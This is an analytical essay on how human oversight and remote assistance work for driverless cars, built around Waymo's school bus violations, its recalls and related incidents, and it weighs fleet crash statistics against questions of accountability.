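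Waymo told a Senate hearing that an assistant's information is "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. An input's importance depends on how strongly it affects the car's movement. Koopman's argument is strong for the red light, where the assistant's answer practically determines whether the car goes, but weaker for a suggested path that the ADS often changes or refuses. The share of sessions in which an answer changes the car's plan would show which kind of input is more common, but all seven companies withheld that figure.

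Yoshida also points out in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* that companies say remote staff have no safety role, yet stress safety records and close monitoring when asked about staff qualifications. Waymo wrote in its letter that 45% of its agents take a random drug and alcohol test every three months. The tests are a sensible precaution, but they would make little sense if an agent's bad answer could not hurt anyone.

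Koopman and the companies disagree less than the argument over job titles suggests. The companies already say that the ADS is driving, and Koopman would prefer to hold the maker responsible for negligent driving whenever the ADS is on, even when it accepts bad advice from a remote assistant. They differ over what a victim should have to prove. Koopman wants the law to judge a computer driver by the same standard as a human one, so that running a red light could itself be evidence of negligence and the victim would not have to find the flaw in the software.

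Koopman strongly advises against making the assistants the main target, because they would become another moral crumple zone, but he does want companies to keep records of who took part in each interaction. Aurora links every recorded session to a specialist's user ID, and Waymo logs each exchange between an agent and a car. None of the seven letters mentions recording why the agent gave a particular answer.

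## Incident investigations: where oversight worked and failed

A remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, one of the few mistakes by a remote agent that federal investigators have described step by step. By then, Waymo, the school district and a federal regulator had known for months that the company's cars sometimes passed stopped school buses.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

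At about 7:55 in the morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which are folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has no central barrier, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a loading bus and stay stopped. NTSB investigators used video to establish what happened next:

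1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, going the same way as the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, using the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
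6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

The Waymo car and five human drivers passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Until the answer arrived, the Waymo car had behaved better than those drivers.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the image, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. The system should therefore have required more checking for a "No" than for a "Yes", but the car acted on a single "No".

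These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

### A priority the software got wrong

Most of what is known about the earlier violations comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to the report, Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, their software classified them as blocking it, and they drove on to clear its path.

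Making way for a bus and waiting for children to cross are both reasonable aims, but waiting should come first when the bus has stopped to let children cross. The software had to rank these aims and wrongly put making way first. Waymo stated that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were working throughout, so a monitor checking for faulty equipment would have found no fault.

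Hafezizadeh, a school district official, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). A driver may go again after stopping at a stop sign, but has to wait at a school bus until its signals turn off. A monitor that checked only whether the car had stopped would also have missed some of the violations.

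### What the cameras recorded

NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* explains that the Austin school district has had cameras on the stop arms of all its buses since 2016. The cameras record vehicles that pass illegally, and the district mails the owner a ticket. In Atlanta, where a Waymo car also drove around a stopped bus, the evidence came from a bystander's phone. Koopman points out that Austin supplied most of the reports because it had the cameras, so the number of known violations in a city depends partly on whether someone recorded them.

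The main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders a software fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 November | The fix starts to reach cars, and Waymo tells the district about its updates |
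| 17 November | The last affected car gets the fix |
| 20 November | The district reports 19 violations and demands that the cars stop running at school hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another bus |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

Waymo's in-service monitoring found the problem. Its staff saw the September event without being prompted by a ticket or a complaint, although they only later recognised it as the first of a series. Engineers then noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. The last software update came eight weeks after the first event, which is quick for a change to some 3,000 vehicles but is also a good part of a school term.

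NHTSA's investigation began with a media report of the Atlanta video. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, and that it kept a safe distance from the children.

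The regulator then asked for far more than the law requires a car to record. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, and of any remote assistance. It also asked for an explanation of the software's decision, the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus, and Waymo's process for grounding its fleet. With this information, an investigator could probably tell a wrong priority from a wrong answer, if Waymo had kept the data.

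### The recall and the violations that followed

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. Companies can often fix software defects without bringing any cars in. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 tickets related to the defect and no collisions.

Austin ISD thought the fix had failed. Its lawyers wrote in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on. But the latest of the 19 was on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update, so some or all of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. That makes them weak evidence that the fix didn't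 work, though they are still good evidence that the letter was premature.

Later violations are harder to excuse. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete. Its new review, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of these later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

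A recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no tickets since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of tickets is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The total number of incidents is confidential.

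The incident on East Oltorf Street also shows why a software fix alone could not have solved the problem. The car correctly stopped and stayed stopped until a person's input led it to proceed.

### The request to stop at school hours

The district's letter of 20 November demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., about eight hours each school day, until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo had not stopped, and Sneed told WSMV (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" and had respectfully declined.

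By then, Waymo and the district had both counted the violations and knew about the software fault. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable while Waymo tried to fix the fault, and more footage of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

Waymo's case rested on a comparison with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said the fix had made its cars better than people around school buses. Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If that is right, replacing robotaxi trips with ordinary car trips at school hours could put children in more danger overall. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the district issued more than 6,700 tickets between August and late November 2025.

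We cannot tell from those 6,700 tickets whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are worse, because a fair comparison needs the number of times each met a stopped bus. Waymo told Shepardson that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country, but the district's average of 1.5 violations a week covers Austin alone. Koopman cites a rough estimate that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure, how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

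Even a good average safety record would not fully answer the district's concern. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin require that no identifiable group bear a greater risk so that everyone else can be safer, and children getting off school buses are such a group. If the cars were worse than human drivers around school buses, a better record elsewhere would not meet that condition.

Waymo also had options between running as usual and stopping for eight hours a day. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses. As far as Koopman knows, Waymo did neither. Koopman also asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions. The district could send $300 tickets, 19 of which came to $5,700, but it could only ask Waymo to stop.

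### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane at a junction. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the one in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

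Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). According to Education Week, the company also claims a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a worse injury, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

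NHTSA is also examining how cautiously the car was driving before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby at drop-off time. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

Two miles an hour might have made the difference. With steady braking, the distance needed to lose speed depends on the square of the speed:

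> lost while braking from 17 mph to 6 mph: 17² − 6² = 253
>
> needed to stop from 15 mph: 15² = 225

A car that braked equally hard from the same place at 15 mph would therefore have stopped just short of her. This rough calculation relies on Waymo's figures, and it doesn't show that 17 mph was reckless. But a careful driver would have seen a line of cars outside a school and expected children to get out of them.

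Remote staff were not involved in trying to avoid the collision and could not have been. Afterwards, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is also examining this response. On the facts published so far, it is a reasonable example of oversight working, because the car stayed where it was after the impact until a person told it to move.

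### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

During the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote assistance staff to confirm that they could cross dark junctions. There were so many requests that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

According to Waymo, these checks had worked well enough during small power cuts. Each request was sensible by itself, but one power cut affected a large part of the fleet at once, and the cars shared a limited supply of human attention. Human drivers at the same junctions were often confused, but each could decide for themselves when to go.

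Waymo has since let the software decide more often. This shortens the queue, but it also means a person looks at the junction less often before the car crosses.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily kept the cars off freeways, but the problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

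A day after those three, a Waymo car encountered a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually because of debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a rolling roadblock, but using common sense to slow down and stay behind the police car. Hogan knew no rule for the situation, but could see that the officer wanted everyone to stay back.

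California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country a few days later. It attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says no collisions or injuries resulted. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo is still working on a permanent fix, and the interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

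In both this case and Austin, Waymo's cars kept breaking a rule that protects pedestrians even after a recall, though they hurt no one. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating for part of the day, but the company assessed the risk itself and refused. In this case, the DMV assessed the risk and ordered the whole fleet off a type of road. That order was also an override, and the most effective one in any of these cases, because it worked without anyone first having to repair the software or watch individual cars.

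It has a cost, however. Passengers lose faster trips, and some will go by human-driven car instead, with the risks that involves.

### An officer's hand signals

Waymo issued a second recall on the same day in November. According to Waymo's account in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

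Apparently the car obeyed the signal only while it could see the officer. A person told to wait keeps waiting when a lorry blocks their view of the officer, because the instruction still holds. The cars at the school buses made a similar mistake, responding correctly at first and then abandoning that response too soon.

In late 2025, an Austin police lieutenant told reporters that officers had seen Waymo's cars drive round them and ignore their directions if the traffic light was green. The police had raised this at monthly meetings with Waymo. The company said then that it had made progress in understanding gestures and was using machine learning to improve further. The published accounts do not show whether the collision behind the recall had the same cause, but Waymo knew of the general weakness about a year before the fix.

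Another recall, in May 2026, involved cars that could detect a hazard and still respond badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane.

### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was the last safeguard, was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at a phone. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had a camera facing the driver, but its managers rarely reviewed the footage for signs of inattention.

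In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car should have stayed still until a person had checked the scene, as the car in Santa Monica did.

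### The overrides nobody hears about

Most of these cases became public because of a crash, a blocked street, a police officer or a camera that the company did not own. When remote agents answer correctly, nothing brings the case to public attention. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a year and get ten wrong. If cameras catch two of those errors, the public learns of two failures and no successes. It would learn the same if the agents had got ten wrong out of only 50, an error rate of 20% instead of 0.1%.

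Case reports therefore cannot show how often oversight works, or whether a company's remote staff do more good than harm. They also leave out less noticeable failures, such as frightening a cyclist or briefly delaying an ambulance. Knowing that the bus was loading also makes the agent's "No" look like an obvious mistake, though the agent's picture may have been unclear.

A good investigation can show how a failure happened. A count of violations would not have shown that the cars were passing school buses partly to avoid blocking them. Companies could make successes just as visible by publishing a random sample of remote sessions, including both right and wrong answers.

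### Sorting the failures

The four questions about oversight were whether it detects what matters, intervenes in time, leads to good choices and leaves someone accountable for the result. The table covers the first three.

| Case | Main failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Choice | Software put clearing the bus's path above staying stopped |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Noticing | The agent did not recognise active signals |
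| Santa Monica | Possibly choice | The car may have been going too fast for a school at drop-off time |
| San Francisco power cut | Timing | Staff could not keep up with the requests |
| Rolling roadblock | Noticing | The car did not grasp what the police car was doing |
| Officer hidden from view | Noticing | The car lost track of an instruction that still applied |
| Flooded lanes | Choice | The car slowed for a hazard it should have stopped for |
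| Uber, 2018 | Noticing | The driver was looking at a phone, and the software misread the pedestrian |
| Cruise, 2023 | Noticing, then choice | The software misread the collision and pulled over |

Some of these labels are debatable. The roadblock could count as a bad choice if the software recognised the police car and decided to pass it anyway, but only Waymo's data could show whether it did. Still, slow human reactions explain few of the failures. A faster connection to the remote desk would not have helped in any of them, and more staff would clearly have helped only in the power cut. More often, the car or the person had at least several seconds to respond but misinterpreted the situation.

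The cases also suggest that no single action is always safe for a car in doubt. Staying still was the right choice beside the school bus and after the collision in Santa Monica, but it blocked the street at San Francisco's dark junctions.

Accountability for crashes has been uneven. After the Uber crash, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Cruise did not mention in its first written report to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a fine. The event log had recorded what happened, but the regulator depended on the company to report it.

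In the Austin case, Koopman found no sign that Texas had taken any regulatory action against Waymo, although a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. Waymo's recall report does identify two bodies that knew about the defect and had the power to act. The Field Safety Committee ordered the fix, and the Safety Board decided on the recall. But the report's chronology doesn't mention the school district's request or who decided to refuse it.

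## Fleet crash statistics and what they leave out

Investigations mostly describe single events that went badly. To find out whether driverless cars are safer overall, researchers compare their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. The argument from outcomes is that if the cars injure far fewer people, it may matter little that nobody inside them exercises moral judgement. Human drivers can weigh reasons, but they also drink, speed and look at their phones, and a pedestrian may be safer with a machine that continuously monitors the road.

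The best evidence that monitoring and human override can replace moral judgement comes from Waymo, the largest American fleet. On its safety page, Waymo compares the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026 with human driving in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided |
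|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the human figure was 3.77.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Nobody records every human crash, so Waymo estimates the human rate in four steps:

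1. It takes police-reported crashes from the areas where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leaving out freeways.
2. It divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles that such vehicles drove. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because a robotaxi's crash rate is also a rate per vehicle.
3. It raises the injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
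4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be large, at about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the reduction there is also 82%.

Time of day could also distort the comparison, since human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study of 127 million miles by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusted for this. Waymo's cars drove disproportionately at risky hours and in risky places, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). That interval reflects chance variation in the crash counts. Uncertainty about the share of crashes that go unreported is harder to quantify, and that share may differ from city to city.

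Fleet crash statistics compare driverless cars with the average for all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act both refer to a competent and careful driver, who would be harder to beat. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can partly allow for newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

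The results may not apply elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was in 15 American cities by August and that its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. The published comparison covers five cities and no freeways, so it cannot show how well the cars handle closed freeway lanes, the problem that led California to restrict the fleet.

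### What independent researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

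IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo's page reports 90% fewer *injury* crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, so they can both be right, even though they give very different impressions of Waymo's safety there.

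IIHS's president accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute's main complaint is that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and the good results cover only Waymo's cars.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out a further problem, which is that companies' written accounts of crashes leave things out. Jang used a language model to judge from these accounts whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Of the crashes where another part of the form named a police agency, the model judged 46% not reportable, based on accounts that never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues also relied on written accounts, so they may have missed some reportable crashes, which would make the true reduction smaller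 than 68%.

The other problem is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. In Jang's sample of fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap.

Jang measured how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash, so the 82% is not necessarily 42% too high. Waymo points out that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself were 95% rarer than for human-driven cars, and empty seats cannot explain that difference.

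Empty cars also add traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars. A rate per mile does not account for the risk from these extra miles. But at 18% of the human injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced to cancel the safety benefit.

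### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet may show none by luck. If a fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance of seeing no deaths would be:

> chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

The chance that a fleet has no deaths falls to 5% when its death rate per mile multiplied by the miles it drives is about 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive about 3 divided by the human death rate per mile before we can conclude, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

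The latest American traffic fatality rates come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026).

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Period | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | Roughly the rate in 2024 | 250 million |
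| 1.10 | 2025 | 273 million |
| 1.02 | First half of 2026 | 294 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough at the 2024 rate but would fall just short at the newer rates, because safer human driving raises the number of miles a fleet needs.

But Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, contrary to the assumption of no deaths. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which a car hit a man and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car, and he died. The Dallas crash happened after the June cut-off and in a city that Waymo's comparison does not cover.

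Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault. Both still belong in the count, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a blameless driver was waiting at a red light. A fleet with one death needs about 465 million miles to pass the same test at the 2026 rate, and a fleet with two needs about 617 million.

The national rate is itself a rough benchmark. It counts people killed, while Waymo's comparison counts vehicles in crashes. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways. A proper test would use the rate at which cars on the same city streets are involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published such benchmarks but says it has not driven enough miles to use them.

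For now, Waymo's crash comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths were probably lower too, since deaths and serious injuries share many causes, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is supporting evidence, though a simulation contains only what its designers put into it.

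### Harm without a crash

The Waymo car that passed a loading school bus on East Oltorf Street hit nobody, so the incident does not appear in the crash comparison. Streetsblog notes that the comparison also leaves out cars that stop in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, no crash database will link the death to the robotaxi.

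Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human crashes do not list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but if a robotaxi passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist and she swerves into the kerb and breaks her wrist, her injury is not counted in the 82% figure.

Human drivers also frighten cyclists and block ambulances, and nobody has a good count of how often they do. These harms are therefore not evidence that robotaxis are worse than people in these respects. But crash statistics leave them out, so a low crash rate is only partial evidence of how well a car behaves.

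### Who bears the remaining risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition about identifiable groups holds for the groups Waymo lists. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all benefit, and pedestrians benefit more than people in general. This is good evidence that robotaxis don't protect their passengers at other people's expense.

The gain is smallest in rear-end collisions. Injury crashes of this kind fell by 48%, and they make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The robotaxi is usually in front. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars are hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. This ratio would be misleading if robotaxis caused these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of that, and Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than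 into human-driven ones.

Smaller groups could still fare worse without affecting these averages. Waymo's page does not separate results for children and adults, or for black and white pedestrians. It would be indefensible to wait until enough children had been injured getting off school buses to allow a comparison, so researchers would have to count how often cars illegally pass stopped buses instead.

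### Separating the car from its oversight

A robotaxi's crash rate reflects its software, its remote staff, the engineers who study its logs and the managers who decide where it may drive. The 82% figure is their combined result, so it does not show whether remote assistants prevented hundreds of crashes, prevented none or caused a few. On its page, Waymo answers a question about remote assistance by citing an outside audit of the programme. The audit is relevant to whether the company runs the programme properly, but it does not measure the programme's effect on crashes.

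Federal crash data do not help much in telling whether a person was doing anything when a driverless car crashed, because companies fill in the operator field differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered "Remote". In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance, and for monthly mileage from every fleet.

Even if companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, comparing trips with and without help could mislead, because cars send requests for help from difficult places. Suppose, using invented figures, that cars without help crash once per 100,000 crossings of ordinary junctions. At confusing junctions, they crash ten times per 100,000 crossings without help and four times with it. If staff helped at all the confusing junctions and none of the ordinary ones, crossings with help would have four times the crash rate of those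 without, even though staff had prevented six in ten crashes at the confusing junctions.

A company could get a better answer in several ways:

- **Simulation.** For each request, it could record what the car would have done without an answer, then simulate the result.
- **Random assignment.** It could take the requests that cars make when they could confidently proceed, send a random half to a person and let the software decide the rest. That would not withhold help from any car that needs it.
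- **Changes in policy.** After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo let its software handle more dark junctions alone. Crashes, delays and near misses per junction, before and after, would give some idea of what the human checks had added.

All three would need to measure more than crashes, because injury counts leave out valuable work such as an assistant helping a car make room for an ambulance.

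### Whether fewer injuries settle the moral question

Those who judge driverless cars by outcomes can cite Waymo's estimate that its fleet, when driving over four million miles a week, was preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days. A city that banned robotaxis because they cannot make moral judgements would be accepting some of those injuries. NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that reinsurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, reached a similar result from their own claims data. Reinsurers do have a reason to be accurate, though the insurance studies were done with Waymo.

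Critics reply that a good overall safety record does not excuse every failure within it. A hospital with a low death rate still has to explain why a surgeon operated on the wrong leg. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument from lower risk may satisfy the victim of an unavoidable crash, but not a child hurt by a fault that the company knew about and had decided to leave unfixed for another month. Streetsblog objects that human driving is too low a standard, and quotes a researcher's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This objection is still about outcomes, because it implies that if injuries are all that matter, a city might do better to spend its money on buses.

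Good outcomes also depend on moral choices that someone has already made. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from 2020, estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes by perceiving better and never being drunk or tired. To avoid the rest, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. If that is roughly right, much of Waymo's record comes from a decision to make its cars drive cautiously, which the people who made it could reverse.

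The crash figures are a strong reason to allow Waymo's cars on the streets where it has tested them. But they don't justify refusing a demand that the cars wait at school buses, because waiting need not worsen their crash record. The harder disagreement is over cases where accountability would lead to more deaths, for example if requiring a person to approve every exception left more cars stranded in traffic. Eggert would accept less accountability for a large enough gain in safety. Someone who thinks people have a right to a decision-maker who can care about them would ask for a larger gain, or refuse, and crash data from more miles of driving will not settle which of them is right.
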